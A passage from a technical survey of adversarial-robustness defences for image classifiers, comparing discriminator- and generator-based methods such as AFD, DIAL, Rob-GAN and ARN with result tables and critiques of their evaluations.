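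Such features might also explain why PGD fails. If a picture's features stay near one centre until the perturbation crosses a decision boundary and then jump to another, the loss is almost flat around the picture, and its gradient gives PGD little information about which way to move. By the counts in the table, CIFAR-10 has the greatest reduction in dimensions, and it also has the largest gap between PGD and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, where AFD's features have 304 dimensions, the gap is about four points. This explanation is a conjecture based on very few networks. CIFAR-10 was also the only dataset on which AFD-WGAN used a gradient penalty, an extra term that controls how steeply the discriminator's score changes, so the training method differed as well as the data.

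### A direct distance penalty

AFD's discriminator would be unnecessary if it were enough to penalise the distance between a picture's natural and adversarial features. Bashivan and colleagues tried this on MNIST by adding the average of

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|$$

to the classification loss. Robust accuracy was only about 80%, and it held up poorly against stronger and unseen attacks. They concluded that direct ways of making the features similar may not give the same robustness as a discriminator.

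A distance penalty is in one respect stricter than AFD, because it compares each picture with its own perturbed copy, as TRADES does. It would penalise a perturbation that gave one cat picture the features of another, which a discriminator conditioned only on the class would miss. Its poor performance may therefore come from how it behaves during training. The penalty treats every direction in the feature space alike, whether or not a change in that direction affects the predicted class. A network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its features and enlarging the weights of its last layer to compensate. AFD normalises its features, which should make that harder, but the paper does not specify whether the network with the distance penalty did the same, what weight the penalty had, or whether that weight was tuned.

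Other results in the paper also limit the conclusion. With a one-layer discriminator, AFD had only 85.96% accuracy on MNIST, so a poor design can lower either method's accuracy by more than ten points. TRADES, which also has no discriminator, had 94.81% under PGD and was within 1.5 points of AFD-WGAN under AutoAttack. The experiment shows that one simple feature penalty performed badly, but not that a discriminator is necessary.

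### Training time

On two graphics processors, an epoch of AFD on CIFAR-10 took 31% longer than one of adversarial training and 4% longer than one of TRADES. AFD's three updates add little time because most of the time goes to generating the PGD examples, and AFD uses each batch for both the discriminator and the extractor. GanDef, which uses a separate batch for the discriminator, took 76% longer than adversarial training.

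## DIAL, a discriminator added to adversarial training

AFD's classification loss uses only natural examples. Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning (DIAL), by Levi and colleagues, adds a discriminator to an existing kind of adversarial training and keeps its full loss. The first version appeared in 2021 and the final one in 2022. Since the base methods already work without a discriminator, DIAL is a good test of how much a discriminator adds.

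DIAL has the same three parts as a domain-adversarial network and uses the same theory as AFD. Its discriminator doesn't receive the class, because the rest of the loss already penalises swaps between classes.

### The gradient reversal layer

A3T and AFD use separate losses to train the discriminator and to make the extractor fool it. DIAL does both with one loss and one backward pass, using a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. The layer sits between the extractor and the discriminator and has no weights. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-r$ in the backward pass, where $r$ is the reversal ratio. The discriminator comes after the layer, so it receives the ordinary gradient and learns to recognise the source. The extractor comes before the layer, so it receives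 the reversed gradient and learns to hide the source.

Take an extractor with a single weight $w = 0.5$, which turns an adversarial input of 2 into the feature $f = 1$. The discriminator also has a single weight, $v = 1$, and puts the chance that the input is adversarial at $1/(1+e^{-vf}) = 0.731$. Its loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the feature is $-0.269$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update of the extractor has these effects:

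| | No reversal | Reversal with $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient that reaches the extractor | −0.269 | 0.134 |
| New weight $w$ | 0.554 | 0.473 |
| New feature $f$ | 1.108 | 0.946 |
| Chance of "adversarial", with the old $v$ | 0.752 | 0.720 |

The discriminator improves in both columns, with $v$ rising to 1.027. Without the reversal, the extractor would make the feature easier for the discriminator to classify.

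The extractor also receives the gradient of the classification loss. If that gradient is $-0.4$, the sum with $r = 0.5$ is $-0.266$, and the feature grows even though the reversed gradient alone would shrink it. With $r = 2$, the reversed gradient is 0.538, the sum is 0.138, and the feature shrinks. The reversal ratio therefore determines how much accuracy the extractor loses in making the source harder to identify.

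Levi and colleagues increase $r$ gradually during training. Ganin and Lempitsky had done the same, with the schedule

$$r(p) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the share of training completed. It starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. They wanted to suppress the noisy signal from a discriminator that has learned almost nothing yet, and they did not tune the schedule. Because the ratio acts only on what passes back through the layer, the discriminator can learn at full speed while $r$ is still close to zero.

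Like the original GAN loss, plain gradient reversal gives the extractor little gradient when the discriminator is much stronger than the extractor. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried training the extractor on the wrong source label, much as A3T does, and saw no significant improvement. However, their two domains were fixed datasets, whereas an attacker's examples change with the network.

The reversed gradient acts on both natural and adversarial features. The first version of GanDef also did this and trained unstably until Liu and colleagues dropped the natural half of the penalty. DIAL keeps both halves, and the gradual increase in $r$ may be part of why this works.

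### DIAL-CE, DIAL-KL and DIAL-AWP

For a natural example $x$ with class $y$ and its adversarial example $x'$, the extractor trains to lower

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,L_{\text{rob}} - r\,\big[L_d(x) + L_d(x')\big],$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $L_d$ the discriminator's loss and $\lambda$ the weight of the robust term. In DIAL-CE, the robust term $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the cross-entropy of the adversarial example with the correct class. In DIAL-KL it is the KL divergence between the predictions for $x$ and $x'$, so DIAL-KL without its discriminator is TRADES.

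DIAL-AWP adds adversarial weight perturbation to DIAL. Before each update, the technique shifts the network's weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss and computes the training gradient at the shifted weights. The aim is a network whose robustness doesn't depend on the exact values of its weights. The natural baseline is TRADES with the same technique (TRADES-AWP).

Levi and colleagues tested all three variants on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, a large network common in this literature, at a budget of about 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. MART, in the third row, is a variant of TRADES that puts more weight on misclassified examples.

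| Training | Natural | AutoAttack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.10% | 51.52% | 56.28% | 54.46% | 53.99% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 56.60% | 55.56% | 54.20% |
| MART | 83.62% | 51.10% | 58.12% | 56.48% | 53.09% |
| DIAL-CE | 89.59% | 49.85% | 54.31% | 51.67% | 52.04% |
| DIAL-KL | 85.25% | 53.75% | 58.43% | 56.80% | 55.00% |
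| TRADES-AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 59.27% | 59.12% | 57.07% |
| DIAL-AWP | 85.91% | 56.78% | 61.10% | 59.86% | 57.67% |

(ATDA, which aligns the two domains without a discriminator, reached only 40.08% under AutoAttack in the same comparison.)

The DIAL networks are 4.3 to 4.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. This drop is about the same as for ordinary adversarial training, and much smaller than AFD-WGAN's 22 points. The table therefore gives no reason to suspect that the discriminator made the gradients misleading.

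The improvement is small, though. DIAL-KL beats TRADES by 0.67 points under AutoAttack and 0.33 points in natural accuracy. DIAL-AWP beats TRADES-AWP by 0.61 and 0.55 points on the same measures. Adding weight perturbation to TRADES gains 3.09 points under AutoAttack, more than four times the gain from replacing TRADES with DIAL-KL.

DIAL's lead also shrinks as the attacks get stronger:

| Lead in points | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
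|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-KL over TRADES | 1.83 | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DIAL-AWP over TRADES-AWP | 1.83 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

About two thirds of DIAL's lead under 20-step PGD disappears under AutoAttack. MART loses all of its lead over TRADES, going from 1.5 points ahead under the weakest attack in the table to 2 points behind under the strongest.

Differences in training details could also produce a lead of 0.67 points. The TRADES row has the same natural and AutoAttack accuracy as the network that Zhang and colleagues released, so it is probably that network rather than one retrained with DIAL's settings. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained TRADES on the same architecture and got 51.75% under AutoAttack, 1.33 points less than the released version. They also trained two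 other defences five times each on WRN-34-10, and the standard deviations under AutoAttack were 0.34 and 0.50 points. I would want several runs of DIAL-KL and TRADES with identical settings before attributing the 0.67 points to the discriminator.

Compared with adversarial training, DIAL-CE gains 4.49 points of natural accuracy and loses 1.67 points under AutoAttack, a trade-off many users would accept. The table does not show how much of this trade-off is due to the discriminator.

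Under AutoAttack, DIAL had 51.00% accuracy on SVHN and 25.87% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.25% and 24.12% for adversarial training. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) gives the same figures for adversarial training and lists TRADES at 49.50% on SVHN and 24.90% on CIFAR-100. DIAL therefore leads adversarial training by 5.75 points on SVHN and 1.75 on CIFAR-100, but leads TRADES by only 1.50 and 0.97 points.

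### What the discriminator adds to each loss

Levi and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one component and measures the change. It credits the discriminator with 2.5 points under 20-step PGD for DIAL-CE, 1.87 for DIAL-KL and 0.83 for DIAL-AWP. Subtracting these gains from the results above gives the accuracy that each network should have without its discriminator:

| Variant | With discriminator | Gain in ablation | Implied without | Closest baseline |
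|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-CE | 54.31% | 2.50 | 51.81% | Adversarial training, 56.28% |
| DIAL-KL | 58.43% | 1.87 | 56.56% | TRADES, 56.60% |
| DIAL-AWP | 61.10% | 0.83 | 60.27% | TRADES-AWP, 59.27% |

For DIAL-KL the numbers fit almost perfectly. Removing the discriminator leaves TRADES, and the implied accuracy is within 0.04 points of the TRADES row.

Without the discriminator, DIAL-CE trains on a mixture of natural and adversarial examples. With $r = 0$, its loss still contains the term $L(x,y)$ for the natural example, which the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues lacks. Levi and colleagues describe this ablated version as standard adversarial training, but the extra term explains why the ablation did not find the 56.28% robust accuracy expected of that method. If it had, the discriminator would have lowered robust accuracy by about two points.

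The same three-way comparison exists for GanDef, on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, also under 20-step PGD:

| | PGD examples only | Natural and adversarial mixture | Mixture plus discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GanDef | 48.33% | 43.48% | 45.62% |
| DIAL-CE | 56.28% | 51.81% (implied) | 54.31% |

In both cases the mixture lowers robust accuracy by four to five points, and the discriminator recovers about half of that loss. Two groups found this with different networks and discriminator placements, so I find it more convincing than either result alone. Much of DIAL-CE's high natural accuracy also probably comes from the natural-example term. On GanDef's network, switching from PGD examples to the mixture raised natural accuracy by 1.64 points, and adding the discriminator raised it by only another 0.35.

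It is less clear why the mixture does so much harm. Waseda and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is batch normalisation, a layer type that rescales activations using statistics from the current batch. Natural and adversarial examples have different statistics, so layers that handle both end up with a compromise that fits neither. They trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a loss like DIAL-CE's, but replaced the discriminator with a penalty on the distance between natural and adversarial features. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.17%, about five points below ordinary adversarial training in the same study. Using separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of example during training raised it to 47.31%.

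This may not be the whole explanation, because on the smaller ResNet-18 the same loss with shared normalisation layers scored 46.50% under AutoAttack, against 42.42% for adversarial training. But the idea isn't specific to a distance penalty, and it would be easy to test on DIAL.

Waseda and colleagues also found that, for more than 40% of the network's weights, the gradient of the feature penalty pointed against that of the classification loss. The conflict came mainly from the part of the penalty that pulls natural features towards adversarial ones. When they blocked that part and also separated the normalisation layers, WRN-34-10's accuracy rose to 47.98% under AutoAttack and from 86.25% to 88.27% on natural examples. DIAL's reversed gradient contains a similar pull on natural features, so a version that reversed the gradient only for adversarial examples, as GanDef V2 in effect does,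 might do better.

In the AWP row, the implied accuracy without the discriminator is one point above TRADES-AWP's, so the discriminator accounts for only 0.83 points of DIAL-AWP's 1.83-point lead under 20-step PGD. The rest presumably comes from some other difference between the two training runs.

Across the three variants, the gain falls as the base method gets stronger. This is partly because a more robust network leaves fewer errors to correct, but the share of remaining errors that the discriminator removes also falls, from 5.2% for DIAL-CE to 4.3% for DIAL-KL and 2.1% for DIAL-AWP. My guess is that stronger training already removes much of what the discriminator would detect, as seemed to happen with A3T. However, three data points under a fairly weak attack are limited evidence.

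### Transferred attacks, unseen attacks and corrupted images

Levi and colleagues also tested DIAL with perturbations computed on another network. Under transferred 20-step PGD, DIAL-CE had 88.60% accuracy, DIAL-KL 84.30%, adversarial training 84.22% and TRADES 84.08%. Each network lost about one point from its accuracy on unmodified pictures, so the ranking is unchanged. DIAL-CE ranks first here but last of the four under AutoAttack. The test is still a useful check for gradient masking, and DIAL passes it because the transferred attacks did far less damage than the white-box ones.

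Levi and colleagues also tested the networks on attacks not used in training and on images degraded by corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather, to see whether the features are robust beyond the training attack. Corruptions are the same for every network and aren't tailored to its weaknesses, so a classifier with high natural accuracy starts with an advantage.

The follow-up by Levi and Kontorovich shows how much results on such tests can differ from results under AutoAttack. Their defence, DBAT, beat every method they compared it with on all 18 corruption types for CIFAR-10, with an average lead of 7.96 points over the runner-up. It also did better by up to 14 points against PGD with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, and by up to 20 against PGD with a limit on the sum of the pixel changes. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy was 40.08%, 11 points lower than that of adversarial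 training. Good results on unseen attacks and corruptions are useful, but they are weak evidence of worst-case accuracy within the usual perturbation budget.

### Later comparisons and reuse

DBAT, by two of DIAL's three authors, starts from the opposite hypothesis, that natural and adversarial images of cats differ enough to deserve separate classes. Its network has 20 outputs for CIFAR-10, a natural and an adversarial one for each of the ten classes, and it predicts the class with the highest output in either version. Training does not try to hide whether an example is natural or adversarial, and the two kinds hardly mix in a two-dimensional plot of the logits.

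The resulting network had 95.01% natural accuracy, compared with 95.43% for a network without any defence. Its accuracy under PGD was 54.61%, level with adversarial training, so a network evidently does not need invariant features to resist the kind of attack used in training. More importantly, its accuracy fell to 40.08% under AutoAttack. Levi and Kontorovich attribute this fall to the adversarial classes, which the network learned from PGD examples alone. Raising the weight of those classes to 8 increased accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.91% and lowered natural accuracy to 92.56%. This network was still less robust than DIAL-CE, but three points more accurate on natural pictures.

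Their AutoAttack comparison on CIFAR-10 leaves DIAL out, and so does the main comparison by Waseda and colleagues. Both use WRN-34-10 and the same budget, so one can set the published figures side by side:

| Method | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL-KL | 85.25% | 53.75% |
| DIAL-CE | 89.59% | 49.85% |
| LBGAT | 88.19% | 52.56% |
| Generalist | 91.03% | 52.91% |
| AR-AT | 90.89% | 50.77% |
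| AR-AT with weight averaging | 90.06% | 54.03% |
| DBAT | 95.01% | 40.08% |

LBGAT aligns the robust network's predictions with those of a second, normally trained network. Generalist trains two networks, one for natural and one for robust accuracy, and periodically merges their weights. AR-AT, from Waseda and colleagues, uses the feature penalty and separate normalisation layers described above. The training settings differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but three of these rows score higher than DIAL-CE on both measures without a discriminator. AR-AT with weight averaging also scores higher than DIAL-KL on both, with natural accuracy almost five points higher. Averaging the weights from different stages of training adds 3.26 points under AutoAttack by itself.

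Levi and Kontorovich did reuse DIAL's F1-robust score, which combines natural accuracy $N$ and robust accuracy $R$ in one number. Their values for adversarial training and TRADES, 0.657 and 0.659, fit the formula

$$F = \frac{2R}{2 + R - N}$$

with $R$ measured under 20-step PGD. On their list of seven defences DBAT comes first, with 0.710. If one puts the AutoAttack figures into the same formula, DBAT gets 0.553 and comes last, while adversarial training gets 0.619 and TRADES 0.631. DIAL-KL would have 0.638 and DIAL-CE 0.622. A combined score is only as reliable as the attack behind it.

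DIAL also has a use outside adversarial robustness. MarrLab's *Trainer DIAL* documents a version in DomainLab, a software package for training classifiers meant to work on kinds of data absent from their training set. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to an image, takes gradient steps within a per-pixel limit, and treats the resulting images as an additional domain with its own weight in the loss. One documented example uses coloured MNIST digits, with the perturbed images adding variety to the training data and no attacker involved.

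## Defences that also train a generator

The defences described so far train only a classifier and a discriminator. Their perturbations come from a fixed procedure, either a gradient attack such as PGD or random noise. The defences below also train a generator, which produces the perturbations, supplies extra training images or cleans each input. Only a generator that cleans inputs stays in the deployed system, so a fair attack has to target it and the classifier together.

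### Generative Adversarial Trainer

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, replaced the fixed step of FGSM with a network. Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$ of a picture $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the pixels. The generator $G$ takes $\Delta$ as its input and outputs a perturbation of the same size as the picture. With $L$ for the cross-entropy loss, the generator and the classifier train to lower

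$$L_G = F_y\big(x+G(\Delta)\big) + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2,$$

$$L_F = \tfrac12 L(x,y) + \tfrac12 L\big(x+G(\Delta),y\big),$$

and take one step each in turn. The classifier's loss is the one that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used for FGSM training, with the generator's output in place of the FGSM example. It has no term for the features, so any invariance they acquire is a side effect of classifying both pictures correctly.

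The constant $c$ takes the place of a perturbation budget. If the generator leaves a picture unchanged, its loss is $F_y(x)$, which is at most 1. A perturbation therefore lowers the loss only if its penalty is smaller than the probability it removes, which limits its Euclidean length to $1/\sqrt{c}$. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. A perturbation of length 1 that lowers the probability to 0.1 reduces the generator's loss from 0.9 to 0.6. If another picture needed a perturbation of length 1.5 for the same effect, the loss would rise to 1.23, so the generator would do better to leave that picture unchanged.

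Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage that the generator can perturb some pictures more than others, whereas fast gradient methods perturb every picture by the same amount. But this flexibility can also hurt robustness at a fixed budget, because the attacker can use the whole budget on every picture, including those the generator hardly perturbed during training.

The main claim is about natural accuracy. Each figure is the average of 50 training runs, with standard deviations between 0.34 and 0.73 points:

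| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 77.48% | 44.32% |
| Random perturbation | 77.59% | 44.43% |
| Fast gradient, per-pixel limit | 78.12% | 45.16% |
| Fast gradient, Euclidean limit | 77.99% | 45.67% |
| Dropout | 78.49% | 46.29% |
| Generator | 80.33% | 50.44% |
| Generator and dropout | 81.62% | 50.71% |

The generator beats dropout by 1.84 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.15 on CIFAR-100, far too much to be chance over 50 runs. But Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network without batch normalisation or weight decay, which they chose because it left more room for improvement. GanDef's undefended CIFAR-10 network was 12 points more accurate than this one. Dropout was probably also at a disadvantage, because dropping half the units weakens a small network more than a large one.

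Adversarial training usually lowers natural accuracy, so the generator's perturbations were probably fairly mild. Lee and colleagues chose each method's settings for the comparison with dropout by its performance on validation data. The settings that give the best natural accuracy may not give the best robustness.

Their robustness test gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the only part that remains after training. The attack was a single gradient step with a Euclidean limit, and they reported the results only as curves. The generator-trained network did better than one trained with FGSM, but as with A3T, a one-step attack cannot distinguish robustness from gradient masking. Training took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method, so the generator saved little computation compared with 7-step PGD, which would take about four times as long going by the number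 of backward passes per batch (eight instead of two).

### Rob-GAN

In *Rob-GAN* (2019), Liu and Hsieh used a generator to produce whole pictures because an adversarially trained network can resist attacks on its training pictures and still fail against attacks on new ones. While training a network on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples, they measured how steeply its loss changed with the pixels. The slope settled at a low level for training pictures but kept growing for test pictures. More training data should narrow this gap, and a generator can supply as much as needed.

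Rob-GAN's discriminator has two outputs. One classifies a picture as natural or generated, counting perturbed natural pictures as natural, and the other predicts the picture's class. In each round of training, the generator turns random noise and a class label into a picture, and PGD perturbs a batch of natural pictures against the current discriminator. The discriminator then trains on the generated and perturbed pictures, but not on the unperturbed natural ones.

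Rob-GAN trains the discriminator to raise $S + C_{\text{nat}}$ and the generator to raise $C_{\text{gen}} - S$, where $S$ is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to the correct source, and $C_{\text{nat}}$ and $C_{\text{gen}}$ are the average log-probabilities of the correct class on natural and generated pictures. In AC-GAN, the earlier model that Rob-GAN builds on, both objectives include $C_{\text{nat}} + C_{\text{gen}}$, so the discriminator has to classify generated pictures even when they are too poor to resemble any class. Liu and Hsieh split this sum between the two networks to remove that requirement.

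A final stage turns the discriminator into a classifier. It drops the prediction of whether a picture is natural or generated and trains the class output on perturbed pictures of both kinds. The classifier learns from the labels of generated pictures only in this stage.

Liu and Hsieh compared the result with ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture, using PGD on a pixel scale from −1 to 1:

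| Dataset | Training | No attack | Small budget | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (0.02, 0.04, 0.08) | Adversarial training | 81.45% | 69.15% | 53.74% | 23.58% |
| | Rob-GAN | 81.1% | 70.41% | 57.43% | 30.25% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) | Adversarial training | 20.05% | 18.3% | 12.52% | 8.32% |
| | Rob-GAN | 32.4% | 25.2% | 19.1% | 13.7% |

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.063 on this scale, between the last two columns. A straight line between them puts adversarial training at about 37% and Rob-GAN at about 42%. (The paper's introduction gives a different pair of figures for CIFAR-10, 29.6% and 36.4%, which do not appear in the results table.)

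On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy hardly changes, so the gain is in robustness. On ImageNet, the generated pictures made the classifier much more accurate in general, but no better at keeping its answers correct under attack. At the largest attack budget, adversarial training still classifies correctly 41% of the pictures it gets right without an attack, and Rob-GAN 42%. At the smallest budget, the shares are 91% for adversarial training and 78% for Rob-GAN. The baseline was also very weak, with 20% natural accuracy.

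The attacker had access to the whole deployed classifier, because the generator is not used after training. Liu and Hsieh do not report the number of PGD steps or the step size. They expected other gradient attacks to give the same results, but Croce and Hein's later tests showed that they often do not. The baseline also lacked the extra pictures, the source-guessing task and the final training stage, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

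Rob-GAN regularises the features only as a side effect. Learning to tell photographs from generated pictures influences the layers that both outputs share, but it rewards any features that separate the two, whether or not those features hide a perturbation. Adding generated pictures to adversarial training has lasted better than the joint game, and the leading RobustBench network relies on such pictures.

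### A learned attacker that starts from noise

A generator that receives a picture or its gradient may produce only one narrow kind of perturbation, which the classifier can then overfit to. Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, tried to avoid this by giving the generator only a vector of 640 random numbers. The generator turns this vector into a perturbation and clips every pixel change to the budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Different random vectors give different perturbations, and generating each one takes one forward pass.

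The generator trains to move the features of perturbed pictures as far as possible from those of natural ones. The classifier trains to lower

$$L(x',y) + \mathrm{OT}\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed picture, $f$ gives the features, and OT is the optimal transport distance between the two sets of features in a batch. This distance pairs natural and perturbed features in the cheapest way and averages the squared distances within the pairs. It regularises the features directly, without a discriminator.

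The distance can pair any two pictures, so it has the same weakness as a discriminator that isn't given the class. Suppose a batch has one cat with feature 0 and one dog with feature 4, and the perturbation swaps their features. Comparing each picture with its own perturbed copy gives an average squared distance of 16. Optimal transport pairs the cat with the perturbed dog and the dog with the perturbed cat, so the distance is 0. As in GanDef, training has to use the labels of the perturbed pictures to rule out the swap.

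On CIFAR-10, with a large network (WRN-28-10), Baytaş and Deb report:

| Attack | Noise-fed generator | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | 41.21% | 46.99% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |
| AdvGAN | 72.44% | 84.98% |

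The method's natural accuracy is within a quarter of a point of an undefended network's, but its robustness depends heavily on the attack. Going from 7 to 100 PGD steps lowers its accuracy by 20 points, compared with 4 for PGD training. Eight steps already cover the whole perturbation budget, so the rest probably help because the loss surface is rough and a short search gets stuck. Under the longest Carlini–Wagner attack, the method's accuracy is 19 points lower than PGD training's, and it was still falling quickly between 20 and 100 steps. The method also does worse than PGD training against AdvGAN, a learned attacker.

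On CIFAR-100, the same defence has 38.25% accuracy under the 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack, 11 points more than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and natural accuracy is 18 points lower. The higher accuracy is hard to believe as a measure of true robustness, and suggests that the attack often failed. Baytaş and Deb took their transport distance from feature scattering, an earlier defence that did badly under AutoAttack, but they did not run AutoAttack on their own networks.

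Their ablation shows where the measured robustness comes from:

| Version | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without the feature penalty | 24.55% | 26.33% | 6.66% |
| Penalty, generator trained on the classification loss | 52.01% | 42.28% | 29.29% |
| Penalty, generator trained on the transport distance | 57.50% | 48.16% | 60.53% |

PGD took 20 steps in all of these. The feature penalty accounts for most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and training on the perturbations alone helps little. This is possibly because the generator receives neither the picture nor its gradient, so a given random vector produces the same perturbation for a cat as for a lorry, whereas an attacker at test time fits the perturbation to each picture.

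The noise adds variety to the perturbations. Baytaş and Deb drew 100 perturbations for every CIFAR-10 test picture at many points during training. The average distance between natural and perturbed features shrank as the classifier improved, but the spread among the 100 stayed about the same, so the generator had not collapsed to a single perturbation. They did not train a version without noise, so it is unclear whether this variety makes the classifier more robust.

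Results from two earlier learned attackers also leave the question open. L2L's attacker network takes the image as input, with or without the gradient, and Baytaş and Deb list the method at 52.12% under 100-step PGD and 57.07% under 100-step Carlini–Wagner. L2L-DA adds random noise and a loss that rewards diversity, and they list it at 38.39% and 37.75% under the same attacks. The figures come from separate papers, so the noise may not be the cause of the difference. But neither method shows the steep decline of the generator that works from noise alone.

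### Attack-invariant features and the cleaning network

*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) returns to cleaning the input. In its adversarial noise removing network (ARN), an encoder $E$ turns a perturbed picture into features, and a decoder turns those features back into a clean picture for an unmodified classifier. Earlier cleaning networks learn to undo particular attacks and may fail on others. To address this, ARN trains a discriminator to identify the attack from the features, and trains the encoder to prevent that identification.

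With $K$ attacks in the training data, the encoder's loss is the cross-entropy between the discriminator's prediction and a uniform guess of $1/K$ for each attack. Suppose there are two attacks and the discriminator is 90% sure of one of them. The loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log 0.9 - \tfrac12\log 0.1 = 1.20,$$

and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the discriminator gives each attack 50%. If the encoder misled the discriminator into being 90% sure of the wrong attack, the loss would be 1.20 again. A3T's encoder can lower its loss by overshooting in this way, but ARN's cannot.

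This discriminator receives only perturbed pictures, so it does not make the features of natural and perturbed pictures alike. The decoder's loss does that, by penalising the squared difference between the cleaned picture and the natural original. A second discriminator compares cleaned with natural pictures and keeps the output from becoming blurred. Another term pulls the features for every attack towards the same bell-shaped distribution, which is meant to bring the features for unfamiliar attacks there too. ARN thus directly regularises the cleaning network's features and leaves the classifier's own features unchanged.

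Zhou and colleagues trained the version below on two forms of PGD, one aimed at any wrong class and the other at a chosen class. The network is a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and the budget is 8/255 for attacks with a per-pixel limit. HGD is an earlier cleaning network guided by the classifier's predictions during training.

| Attack | ARN | HGD | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.79% | 89.59% | 87.14% |
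| PGD (used in training) | 61.34% | 60.56% | 48.98% |
| AutoAttack | 61.06% | 57.66% | 46.34% |
| JSMA, which alters selected pixels | 64.51% | 61.35% | 55.41% |
| Spatial transformation | 63.19% | 57.11% | 55.14% |
| Faster Wasserstein attack | 75.83% | 62.33% | 59.68% |
| PGD at a budget of 0.05 | 50.55% | 42.03% | 40.91% |

ARN's lead over HGD is under one point on the training attack and 3 to 13 points on the others, which is consistent with the idea of attack-invariant features. An ablation also supports the idea, since ARN generalised less well without the discriminator's term. However, the two training attacks are closely related, so the discriminator had a narrow range of differences to remove. ARN also works in front of classifiers it was not trained with, giving 66.62% accuracy under PGD with a Wide ResNet and 63.85% with a VGG-19.

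The comparison with adversarial training is less fair than it looks. The attacks on ARN and HGD targeted the classifier behind them and ignored the cleaning network, while adversarial training apparently faced attacks on the very network under test. Zhou and colleagues did also run attacks through the cleaning network. These are the results on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, for the form of PGD that aims for a chosen class:

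| Cleaning network | Attacker ignores it | Attacker includes it |
|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN | 96.80% | 0.16% |
| HGD | 98.70% | 37.50% |
| ARN | 98.71% | 41.48% |

Adversarial training, which has no cleaning network to ignore, had 91.62% accuracy under this form of PGD. ARN is the best of the three cleaning networks but 50 points worse than adversarial training once the attacker uses the whole pipeline. An attack that accepted any wrong class would probably lower its accuracy further. (APE-GAN's collapse was no surprise. *APE-GAN* (2017) trains a GAN to map adversarial examples back to their originals, and *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) already lists it among the cleaning methods that Carlini and Wagner had defeated.)

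On CIFAR-10, the adaptive test used BPDA, the approximation that Athalye and colleagues developed for components without a useful gradient. BPDA runs the picture through the cleaning network but computes the gradient as if cleaning changed nothing. ARN had 39.25% accuracy under 100 steps of this attack, compared with 61.34% when the attacker ignored the cleaning network. But ARN is differentiable, so an attacker can use the exact gradient instead. On MNIST, ARN's accuracy was 75.30% under BPDA, nearly 34 points higher than under the exact gradient, so the 39.25% on CIFAR-10 may also overstate its robustness.

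A follow-up by some of the same researchers helps explain these failures. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed three cleaning networks, including APE-GAN and HGD, in front of adversarially trained classifiers. When they attacked the whole pipeline, adding a cleaning network could make the system less robust than the classifier alone, because cleaning networks have adversarial examples too. In one measurement, the perturbed pictures differed from their originals by an average of 7.51, as a sum of absolute pixel changes, and cleaning increased that average to 18.68.

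They traced part of the problem to training on adversarial examples computed against the classifier alone. Retraining APE-GAN and HGD on attacks against the full pipeline made both more robust but did not entirely remove the harm. Their method, JATP, therefore also penalises the cleaning network when a perturbation changes the pipeline's features. JATP is close to adversarial training, but it updates only the cleaning network's weights.

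### Separating the features instead of cleaning the picture

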